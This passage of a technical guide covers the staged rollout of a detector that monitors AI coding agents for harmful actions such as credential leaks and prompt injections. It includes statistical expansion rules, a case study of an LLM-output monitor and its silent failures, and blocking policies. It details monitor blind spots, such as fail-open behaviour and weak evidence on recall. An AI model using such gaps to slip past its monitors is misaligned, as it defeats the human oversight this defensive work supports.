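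The detector passes the delay test because even the upper end of the interval is well below 250 milliseconds. The result for failures is inconclusive because the detector might reduce them slightly or cause nearly 4 more per 1,000 actions.

The team could have predicted this problem. The interval for failures extends about 3.0 on either side of the estimate, which is more than the margin of 2, so a detector with a measured effect of zero would still not pass. A harmless detector would have only about a one-in-four chance of passing. The team should estimate *s* before switch-on by comparing the two halves of the baseline, although these shorter periods will make *s* look somewhat too large.

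One solution is to use different margins for different numbers of machines. Cuzick and Sasieni recommend a smaller margin when the possible harm is more serious, and harm to 50 developers is more serious than harm to five. The example team might tolerate anything below 5 extra failures per 1,000 actions, or two a day, on five machines for a month, while keeping the margin of 2 for the whole fleet. The interval of −2.2 to 3.8 would then justify adding four machines. With five machines running the detector, the interval would shrink to about 1.4 on either side of the estimate, narrow enough to test the stricter margin. The team must set both margins in advance and ask developers what they would tolerate. If developers would accept only a margin below 5 on five machines, a harmless detector would be less likely to pass, with a chance of only about 50% at a margin of 3.

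A change can do real harm and still pass a test with a generous margin. The TARGIT-A trial tested a form of radiotherapy given during breast cancer surgery, with a margin of 2.5 percentage points for cancers returning in the same breast within five years. According to Cuzick and Sasieni, the interval for the difference ran from 0.33 to 2.09 points, so the treatment passed. Yet it had 24 recurrences against 11 for standard radiotherapy, a statistically significant difference. The example team should investigate any significant increase in failures or delays, even one within the margin.

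Schumi and Wittes (2011) point out in *Through the looking glass* that careless work also makes a non-inferiority test easier to pass. If a trial accidentally mixes its two groups, the difference between them shrinks. Similarly, a detector that was off for half of the live period would appear to do about half as much harm, which is one reason to check that it ran throughout. They also warn about trials that could not have distinguished a good treatment from a useless one. Planted events address this problem for the detector, because a useless detector would miss them.

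### Passing every condition

*Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024) describes the written rule Spotify uses to decide whether to release changes to its service. At least one target measure must improve, every protected measure must pass a non-inferiority test, no measure may become significantly worse, and checks on the experiment itself must find no fault.

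When a change must pass every non-inferiority test, the tests don't need a stricter significance level, because one harmful effect is enough to stop the release. However, requiring a pass on every test makes good changes fail more often. If a harmless change has an 80% chance of passing each of ten independent tests, its chance of passing all ten is 0.8<sup>10</sup>, or about 11%.

The example team can estimate this risk for its own rule. With the figures above, a harmless detector has about a 98% chance of passing on delay and a 90% chance of passing on failures with a margin of 5. A detector with a recall of 95% would catch at least 28 of 30 planted events 81% of the time. If these results are independent, the chance of passing all three is:

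0.98 × 0.90 × 0.81 ≈ 0.71

A good detector would therefore fail to meet at least one condition about three times in ten. Withdrawing it every time would be wasteful, so the rule needs a middle option. *Informing efficient randomised controlled trials* suggests that pilot studies use green for go, amber for amend and red for stop. For the detector, green would mean expanding to more machines, amber would mean keeping it on the canary while the team fixes or measures something, and red would mean withdrawing it.

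Researchers disagree about how strictly to follow such rules. Mellor and colleagues prefer to treat criteria as guidelines, because small pilots can miss a threshold by chance and unexpected events can make a criterion irrelevant. They also mention a stricter approach in which the decision depends on the worst result. The stricter approach suits the detector team better, because the team has more reason to explain away a bad result than a good one. The team could still allow discussion to change "expand" to "hold", but not the reverse.

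### A documented case on one host

Wu's October 2026 study is the closest documented example of someone writing such a rule and then following it. Wu was deciding whether to give a detector more authority on one host, not whether to add machines, but he faced the same problem of judging his own detector.

The system on that host uses language models to write regular digests and analyses. In an earlier study, Wu found that people reading the finished text had discovered about 70% of the system's silent failures, while thousands of automated tests kept passing. He built an "observer" to automate part of this reading. It looks for internal errors that the system has turned into plausible text, such as an analysis of a "platform crisis" that a language model had invented from an error page. The observer checks each text against five fixed rules, and if one is triggered, a language model judges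 the text. The model must quote its evidence word for word, and the program discards any quotation not found in the text.

Wu tested the fixed rules offline on 14 examples. The rules caught all six failures he had designed them to catch and flagged none of the four sound texts. When he disabled the rule that had caught a failure, that failure went undetected, which confirmed that every rule he tested was necessary. But the rules missed all four held-out failures, which were of kinds he had written no rule for.

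The observer then ran in shadow mode. Wu set three conditions for promoting it, which he says he recorded before reading the shadow data:

- No recurring false alert remained unfixed.
- The observer had raised at least one confirmed correct alert, or had gone through a clean window without alerts.
- Days without alerts cost almost nothing, because they needed no calls to the language model.

After Wu fixed the false alarm about star ratings from the first production run, the observer raised no alerts for 26 days, from 30 June to 25 July. He checked the conditions on 24 July and switched the observer to "enforcing" mode the next day. In this mode the observer could lower a quality score and page a person, but it still could not block or change text.

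Wu planned to study 14 days in enforcing mode and observed 12. His rules excluded the first day because the record did not yet include the mode, and the computer was off when it should have recorded the last day. The observer raised no alerts in those 12 days. Precision would have been zero divided by zero, so Wu reported it as undefined. A rule prevented him from presenting 12 days without a false positive as perfect precision.

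During the project the observer also had ten silent failures of its own:

| Failure | Consequence |
|---|---|
| It could not find the production job list | It scanned three disabled jobs for five days |
| The language model saw only part of a long text | It reported an intact text as cut off |
| Preview runs saved their results | They contaminated the production record |
| Automated tests wrote to the production history | Invented failures polluted the evidence for about two months |
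| The launcher never loaded the mode setting | Switching to "on" would have changed nothing |
| Verdicts arrived after the scoring step had started | Reports described an effect on scores that did not exist |
| The program attached a confidence figure to the wrong verdict | 90% confidence in rejecting an alert looked like 90% confidence in the alert |
| The program ignored errors when saving its report | It would have recorded success after losing the report |
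| A check for duplicate links ignored relevant dates | It twice blamed a working mechanism |
| The list of failure codes was out of date | A day of total failure could have looked clean |

Wu found the contaminated records and the disconnected switch because he ran checks before promoting the observer. Otherwise he would have drawn conclusions from those records.

### Does a clean window justify promotion?

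The case for Wu's rule is that promotion was easy to reverse. Changing one setting would return the observer to shadow mode, and 26 days without alerts suggested that it would not bother anyone with false alarms. Waiting for a correct alert could have kept it in shadow mode indefinitely. The example canary has the same problem. If one action in 20,000 is harmful and the detector's recall is 80%, the canary has only a 27% chance of producing a correct alert in 8,000 actions, so requiring one would usually hold back a good detector.

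The argument against adding machines is that a detector that catches nothing would also produce a period without alerts. The observer's offline results made this a serious possibility, at least for new kinds of failure, and later events strengthened the doubt. On 18 August, nine days after the study ended, a person reading a nightly report noticed two false labels describing how reliable its sources were. None of the observer's rules could have detected them. Wu added a sixth rule the same day. By 5 October, the production history contained another 56 enforcing-mode records, still without an alert.

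A clean window is therefore decent evidence about false alerts but almost no evidence about recall. That was enough for Wu's decision, where the worst likely result was an unnecessary page, but a team that planned to rely on the detector or let it block actions would need more. Wu could have gathered evidence about recall without waiting for a real failure by planting a few known failures in the live text, as the example team's rule requires.

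The study also has the usual limits of a single-author report on the author's own system. Wu designed the observer, labelled the test cases and decided what counted as success. Anthropic's Claude helped build the observer and label the cases, and it drafted the paper. No independent reviewer checked the labels. Readers can check many of the figures using the public code and records, but these cannot show how the observer would perform on another system. Improvements to the system may also have left the observer with fewer failures to find.

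According to the paper's summary, the final analysis rules were fixed before the enforcing period began, but Wu dates them to 31 July, five days after the first enforcing day. Elsewhere he claims only that he fixed them before reading the data. The 26 clean days cover only the rules for plausible-looking errors. The check for duplicate links produced its two false positives during the same period, and a person caught them by reading the observer's daily reports, so someone had seen part of the observer's output before the formal review on 24 July. A team that wants a stronger guarantee should give a dated copy of its rule to someone outside the project before switch-on.

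### GitHub's limit on lost recall

A team often changes its detector during a hold, for example by raising the threshold to stop a recurring false alert. This can make the alerts look better while the detector misses more attacks. GitHub used a rule that guards against this when it tested a language model to remove false alerts from its scanner for leaked passwords and keys. According to GitHub's *How to evaluate LLMs before production*, an experiment could advance only if any fall in recall stayed within a range the team had set beforehand. Among the versions that met this condition and the limits on cost, speed and reliability, GitHub chose the one that removed the most false alerts.

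The chosen version removed 95% of false alerts in an offline dataset while keeping recall within a range that GitHub doesn't publish. The result justified a live experiment but did not prove that the system would work as well in production. Wakabayashi's related post, *Making secret scanning more trustworthy*, describes the approach as still under evaluation on larger datasets and live traffic.

The example team can apply the same rule by repeating its 30 planted events after every change. It could reject any change that makes the detector miss more than one event it previously caught, or catch fewer than 28 in total. The team must use the same events each time, because an easier set could hide a loss. GitHub also recommends changing one major thing at a time, so the team knows what caused any difference.

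Improving recall can also increase false alarms. When Pal and colleagues added a list of forbidden requests to their list of allowed ones, their system caught 98.0% of the unwanted messages in their benchmark, up from 95.3%, but wrongly blocked 8.2% of the harmless ones, up from 3.6%. The example team should therefore also replay the baseline after each change, to check that reviewers would still have time to handle the expected alerts.

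The count of false alerts should come from the reviewers' labels, not from the number of closed alerts. GitHub points out that developers may close a correct alert because they have replaced the password or accepted the risk.

### A completed rule for the example fleet

Permission to expand should also expire under certain conditions. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026), a survey of AI agents that run computer services, recommends that an agent return to shadow mode when its telemetry coverage changes and stay there until new tests support promoting it. The example rule has a similar provision. The rule's numbers are illustrative, and another team should replace them with its own.

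**Expansion rule: one canary, 49 passive machines**

**Approval.** The security lead and a developer from outside the detector team sign this rule before switch-on. Nobody changes it after reading live data.

Before the team decides whether to add machines, the detector runs for at least 20 working days, including a month-end, and scores at least 6,000 actions. At least 1,000 of these are shell commands and at least 300 are web requests. The team extends the trial only if it has not reached these minimums.

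| Condition | Expand | Hold | Withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector running | It scored at least 99% of recorded actions, and every daily test alert reached a reviewer | A gap occurred | The team cannot explain or fix the gap during the hold |
| Extra delay per tool call | Whole 95% interval below 250 ms | Interval includes 250 ms | Whole interval above 250 ms |
| Extra failures per 1,000 actions | Whole 95% interval below 5 | Interval includes 5 | Whole interval above 5 |
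| Alerts expected from five machines | No more than 6 a day | 7 to 12 a day | More than 12 a day |
| False alerts with the same cause on three or more days | None, or all explained and included in the forecast | At least one unexplained | Still unexplained after the hold |
| Planted events caught | 28 to 30 of 30 | 24 to 27 | 23 or fewer |

The team switches the detector off at once if it blocks an action, repeatedly crashes the coding agent or exposes recorded prompts. A daily sequential test on failures can also trigger a stop.

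**Decision.** The worst result in the table determines the outcome. Discussion can make the outcome more cautious but not less.

To expand, the team installs the same version of the classifier on four more machines, one picked at random from each of the other four kinds of workstation. It keeps the same threshold and uses alert-only mode.

During a **hold**, the detector stays on the canary for up to 20 more working days while the team fixes or measures the problem. After any change to the detector, the team replays the baseline and repeats the planted events. The changed detector may miss at most one event that it caught before the change. The team allows only one hold, and withdraws the detector if it still does not meet every condition.

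**Withdraw.** The team removes the detector, restores the machine's settings and records the reason. A new version needs a new trial.

If the detector, threshold, coding agent or telemetry fields change before installation, permission to add machines expires, and the team must repeat the affected checks.

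## Adding machines in stages and moving from alerts to blocking

If the canary meets every condition of the expansion rule, the team can put the detector on more machines. Going straight from 1 machine to 50 would raise the reviewers' load from less than one alert a day to about 40 and leave no passive machines for comparison. The example team therefore expands from 1 machine to 5, then 15, then 50, all in alert-only mode, and decides separately whether to turn on blocking.

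### The four stages

Suppose the fleet has ten machines of each of five kinds: Windows desktops, Windows laptops, Macs, Linux laptops and database workstations.

| Machines with the detector | Which machines | New question | Working days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A typical Windows desktop | Does the detector run without harming the machine? | 20 |
| 5 | One more at random from each of the other four kinds | Does it behave the same with other systems, software and users? | 20 |
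| 15 | Two more of each kind, one with a light workload and one with a heavy one | Can the reviewers keep up, and do less common problems appear? | 10 |
| 50 | The other 35 | Can the reviewers and shared servers handle the whole fleet? | 20 |

The second stage is as long as the first because each new kind of machine could have its own slow-developing fault, such as a memory leak. The four new machines already have baselines from when they were passive, so the team only has to freeze the data from the 20 days before it switches on the classifier on each one.

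At the rate measured in replay, 2 alerts per 1,000 actions, 15 machines would raise about 12 alerts a day. Reading them takes two hours, so a reviewer with one free hour needs help before this stage starts. If a problem affects five of the 50 machines, there is an 85% chance that the 15 include at least one of them.

In the last stage, the team should install the detector on the remaining 35 machines in two random batches a week apart. This leaves 17 or 18 passive machines for comparison for one more week. After that, the team can only compare the fleet with its own earlier data.

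This plan is slow. The first three stages take 50 working days. At the assumed rate of one harmful action a day, about 45 of the 50 harmful actions in that time would happen on machines without the detector. Replaying the passive machines' telemetry every night would find some of these a day late, but reviewers would have to read the whole fleet's alerts from the start. A team that expects frequent attacks has good reason to shorten the stages.

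### Combining results from several machines

The team should first estimate the detector's effect on each machine separately, with the same difference-in-differences calculation as for the canary, and only then average the results. Here are made-up results for the second stage:

| Machine | Extra failed actions per 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Windows desktop (the canary) | 0.8 |
| Windows laptop | −1.4 |
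| Mac | −0.9 |
| Database workstation | −1.3 |
| Linux laptop | 5.3 |
| **Average** | **0.5** |

If the passive machines' changes still have a standard deviation of 1.5, the 95% interval for the average runs from −0.9 to 1.9. The upper end is below 2, the stricter margin for the whole fleet, so the detector would pass. But failures on the Linux laptop have nearly doubled from a baseline of about 6 per 1,000. If all ten Linux laptops reacted the same way, their users would have about 21 extra failures a day in total.

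The narrow interval assumes that the detector has the same effect on every machine and that only chance separates the results. To let the machines differ, the team can use the jackknife, which recalculates the average with each machine left out in turn. Zhao, Liu and Deb (2019), in *Safely and Quickly Deploying New Features with a Staged Rollout Framework*, use a version that leaves out groups of users, because one person's sessions tend to resemble each other. With *R* machines, the variance of the average is:

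Variance = (*R* − 1)/*R* × Σ (average without machine *r* − overall average)²

Leaving out the Linux laptop lowers the average to −0.7, while leaving out any other machine gives an average between 0.4 and 1.0. The formula gives a variance of 1.6, so the standard error is 1.26. With only five machines, the 95% interval extends 2.78 standard errors each way, from −3.0 to 4.0, and the detector no longer passes.

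The team can also estimate how much the detector's true effect differs between machines. The five results have a variance of 8.0, of which chance accounts for about 2.25 (1.5²). The remaining 5.7 corresponds to a standard deviation of 2.4 failures per 1,000. Five machines are too few to measure this well, but if the detector had the same effect on every machine, a spread this large would occur only about 1% of the time.

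The team should examine the laptop rather than rely on a wider interval. If the detector conflicts with the Linux version of a container program, the team should report Linux laptops separately, because an average over all five machines would misrepresent both groups. It should also apply the earlier limit of 5 extra failures to each machine. The Linux laptop's interval runs from 2.2 to 8.4, which includes 5, so the result is "hold" regardless of the average.

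Real experiments have the same problem. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues, 2026) tested ways of maintaining a model while its data change. Sending 10% of the data to a new model during its trial, instead of 20%, gained the equivalent of 12,384 correct predictions on one data stream and lost 2,945 on another. The average over four streams was a gain of 2,406, so choosing 10% based on the average would have made results worse on the second stream.

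### Which changes cancel earlier evidence

Results from one stage support the next only if the team is still testing the same thing.

| Change | What the team must repeat | What still counts |
|---|---|---|
| New model, prompt or detection rules | Replay, planted events and live checks, starting with one machine | The recorded baselines |
| New threshold | The alert forecast and planted-event count, using saved scores | Results on crashes, and usually on delays |
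| New or altered telemetry field | The baseline recording, replay and planted events | The written limits and reviewers' definitions |
| New reviewer | The practice labels | All results about the detector's effect on machines |
| Another machine of a tested kind | The switch-on tests on that machine | Everything from earlier stages |

If the threshold determines which actions go to a slower model, changing it can change the delays, so the team has to time the tool calls again.

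The risk of adding new detection rules is easy to underestimate because the program itself stays the same. The security company CrowdStrike sends files of new rules to its Falcon sensor, which runs on customers' computers. According to The Hacker News (2024), one of these files crashed millions of Windows devices on 19 July 2024.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a type of rule that the company had introduced that February. The rule type's definition listed 21 input fields, but the sensor supplied only 20. Earlier rules had a wildcard in the last field, so the sensor never read the missing value. One of the July rules required a specific value there, so the sensor read past the end of its list and Windows crashed.

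The checks before release all missed this. The 12 automated test cases used a wildcard in the 21st field, and the program that validated new rules assumed the sensor would supply 21 inputs. The new type of rule had passed a stress test, but the test used a different rule. CrowdStrike sent out the July rules partly because earlier releases had succeeded, according to its preliminary review, republished by Publicnow (2024). Three rules of the same type had worked in April, but none had used the 21st field. The Windows certification tests for each version of the sensor used the rule files current at the time, so they couldn't cover files that CrowdStrike wrote later.

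CrowdStrike concluded that it should release every such rule in stages, so a new rule must now pass a canary test before moving to progressively larger groups of machines. After each stage, the company waits, collects telemetry and rolls the rule back if it finds a problem. Customers can also choose when and where to receive these updates. In 2025 Microsoft began requiring security vendors in its Virus Initiative, a partner programme, to release updates gradually and monitor them.

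A staged rollout would probably have contained this fault quickly, because an affected sensor crashed the next time Windows sent it the relevant kind of notification. But a stage can reveal a fault only if some activity uses the changed part, as the Google outage of June 2025 showed. If the example team needs an urgent rule against a new attack, it could run the rule on one machine for an hour and then on five for a day, as long as it also sends test events that trigger the rule.

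### How quickly to expand

Zhao and colleagues developed their method at Uber, where engineers release new app features to a growing share of users. A sequential test runs throughout and stops the expansion if an important measure gets significantly worse. Zhao and colleagues compared three ways of choosing the next step in the expansion.

A time-based schedule fixes the steps in advance, such as 1%, 5%, 20%, 50% and 100% of users, a day apart. A power-based schedule calculates how much data the test needs to detect a change of a chosen size, and expands far enough to collect it, up to a limit for each stage. At the 5% significance level, the approximate number of observations for each group is:

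*N* ≈ 7.8 × (0.35 − 0.79 ln *β*) × (*v*₁ + *v*₂) / *δ*²

*δ* is the smallest change worth detecting, *β* is the accepted chance of missing it, and *v*₁ and *v*₂ are the variances of the measure in the two groups.

A risk-based schedule starts with an assumption about how harmful the feature might be and updates it as data arrive. It then expands as far as it can while keeping this condition true:

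P(total harm > *C*) ≤ *R*

*C* is the largest loss the team will tolerate and *R* is the accepted chance of exceeding it.

Zhao and colleagues tested the schedules in 200 simulated rollouts of a faulty feature, using real data with an artificial change of about 5%. The risk-based schedule detected the fault after an average of 44 hours, compared with 54 for the power-based one and 52 and 58 for two time-based ones. It was also the fastest to release a harmless feature. But it exceeded the tolerated loss in 12% of the faulty rollouts when *R* was 10%, and the slower time-based schedule exceeded it no more often. They recommend starting with a time-based schedule, which is simple, gives developers more control and is safe enough for most releases.

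That recommendation applies even more strongly to a detector of rare events. The power formula works well enough for side effects. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in failures from 6 to 8 per 1,000, the team needs about 44,000 actions with the detector and as many without it. Five machines would take 22 working days, or longer if failures come in bursts. But the whole fleet produces only about one harmful action a day, so a test of recall would need more data than 50 machines could supply in a reasonable time. The schedule would then expand to its limit at every stage, adding machines faster when the team could learn less about missed attacks.

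When events are rare, risk-based schedules depend heavily on what the team assumes about their rate before testing. Suppose the classifier would have wrongly blocked none of 8,000 harmless actions on the canary, and the team accepts a 10% risk that the true rate would cause more than 10 wrongful blocks in the next 20 days. If the team initially treats all rates as equally likely, it can turn on blocking for about 4 machines. With another standard assumption that favours low rates, the same data would allow about 7. The example team therefore does better with fixed stages and a minimum amount of activity in each.

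### Blocking needs its own trial

A wrong block could delay an urgent fix or leave a database change half finished. Passing all four alert-only stages doesn't show that the detector is accurate enough to block actions, so blocking should also start on one machine, with one rule.

Suppose a wrongful block costs *c* minutes, and a correct block saves *b* minutes compared with raising an alert. Blocking saves time on average if the share of blocks that are correct is greater than:

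*c* / (*b* + *c*)

If a wrongful block wastes 15 minutes and a correct one saves four hours, this is about 6%. If a wrongful block ruins an overnight job and wastes eight hours, it rises to 67%. The same rule could therefore be worth enforcing while a developer is watching but not overnight. If a reviewer can easily undo an action after an alert, *b* is close to zero and blocking has little advantage over alerting.

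The first rules to promote should be accurate ones that prevent irreversible harm. In Lumen, Wazuh usually promotes the rules for prompt injection and malicious links to Block and the one for sensitive data to Redact, and leaves most others at Log. The example team would do better to start with the rule for credentials sent to outside addresses, because these are relatively easy to recognise and nobody can undo a leak. Recognising a prompt injection requires judging what the text is trying to do, so that rule should stay in alert-only mode for longer.

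Detections can trigger responses milder than a block. *SECUREVENT* (Liang, 2026) proposes a monitoring system for networks of programs that exchange messages. After a period in shadow mode, a low-confidence detection would produce an alert with extra detail. A medium-confidence one would increase logging or make the sender log in again, and a high-confidence one would slow or quarantine the sender. The system would rarely delete messages because investigators may need them as evidence. A monitor for a coding agent could ask the user for confirmation at medium confidence and, at high confidence, pause the agent while preserving its work.

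Liang's prototype gives limited support for treating fixed rules and model scores differently. On synthetic attacks, fixed rules raised no false alarms but caught only 53%. A statistical detector caught all of the attacks with a false positive rate of 1.21%, and a combination of the two caught 97% with no false alarms. Liang doesn't claim these as benchmark results, and live work would be messier. Still, it makes sense to let a precise fixed rule start blocking first while a person reviews the model's more doubtful detections.

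The block message should explain which action the detector stopped and why, because a user can't tell from a score of 0.93 whether the block was correct. The user could then override an ordinary block by giving a reason, but releasing a credential would need a second person's approval. The coding agent must never be able to approve its own override. Reviewers should read every override, since users sometimes override correct blocks and accept wrong ones to save time.

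Before enforcement starts, the team should count how many blocks the new rule would have caused and read each case. It should also decide what happens if the detector fails. Lumen lets the action proceed if detection fails or the verdict arrives too late, which avoids disrupting people's work but leaves them unprotected during a fault. The team therefore needs an alarm for missed checks.

For a trial on five machines, the team might return a rule to alert-only mode if any of these happens:

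- A wrongful block destroys work or delays an urgent fix.
- The same harmless activity causes blocks on two different days.
- The rule causes more than two wrongful blocks in a week.
- The detector's model, rules or input fields change.

Anyone on call should be able to turn blocking off immediately, but turning it back on should require approval from the people who signed the trial's rule.

### When to retrain and when to roll back

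A detector that worked during the trial can get worse as developers change tools and attackers change methods. Sadeghian and colleagues studied this problem, called concept drift, on 13 data streams unrelated to security. Their system could retrain the model, alert a person or return to the previous version. It retrained only if it detected drift, had enough recent labels and measured a real loss of accuracy. If it detected drift but the other conditions weren't met, it raised an alert.

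Each retrained model handled 20% of the data until the system had 300 labelled examples, then all of it for another 600. The system rolled back to the old model if the new one's accuracy was more than 3 percentage points lower, if the input looked corrupted, or if the new model did worse than always guessing the most common answer.

Changing these settings had no consistent effect. On four streams, halving both windows improved the results, and so did doubling them. On two other streams, neither change had a clear effect. Reducing the rollback margin to 1 point helped on those two streams but not clearly on the first four, and raising it to 5 points made no clear difference in either group. The researchers advise others to repeat the tests on their own data, so the example team shouldn't copy these numbers.

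Removing the canary stage, and with it the ability to roll back, improved the overall score on 11 of the 13 streams when retraining took few resources. The canary stage had blocked many new models that would have helped. This is evidence that caution can reduce performance, but it is weak evidence against canaries for safety classifiers, because the score treated every wrong prediction as equally bad and a missed credential leak is much worse than a false alert. The researchers warn that the rankings could change if some errors counted more than others.

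Overall accuracy would also be a poor trigger for rolling back the example detector, because with one harmful action in 20,000, a detector that flagged nothing would be 99.995% accurate. Even where accuracy is a useful measure, Sadeghian and colleagues calculate that 600 labelled examples are enough to reliably detect only differences of about 1.7 to 3.4 points or more. The team should instead compare versions on the planted events, the replayed alerts and the machines' health.

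The response should depend on the cause of the problem. If an update has emptied a telemetry field, the team should repair the field rather than retrain the detector on bad data. If the input is sound but a new version of the detector misses more planted events, the team should restore the old version. If developers have started a new kind of project and the reviewers have few labels for it, the team should watch the alerts more closely until it has enough examples to retrain. Liang similarly advises examining analysts' feedback before using it as training data.

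A rollback also brings back the old version's weaknesses. If the team had retrained the detector because it missed a particular attack, the restored model would miss that attack again, so somebody should check for it by hand until a better version is ready.
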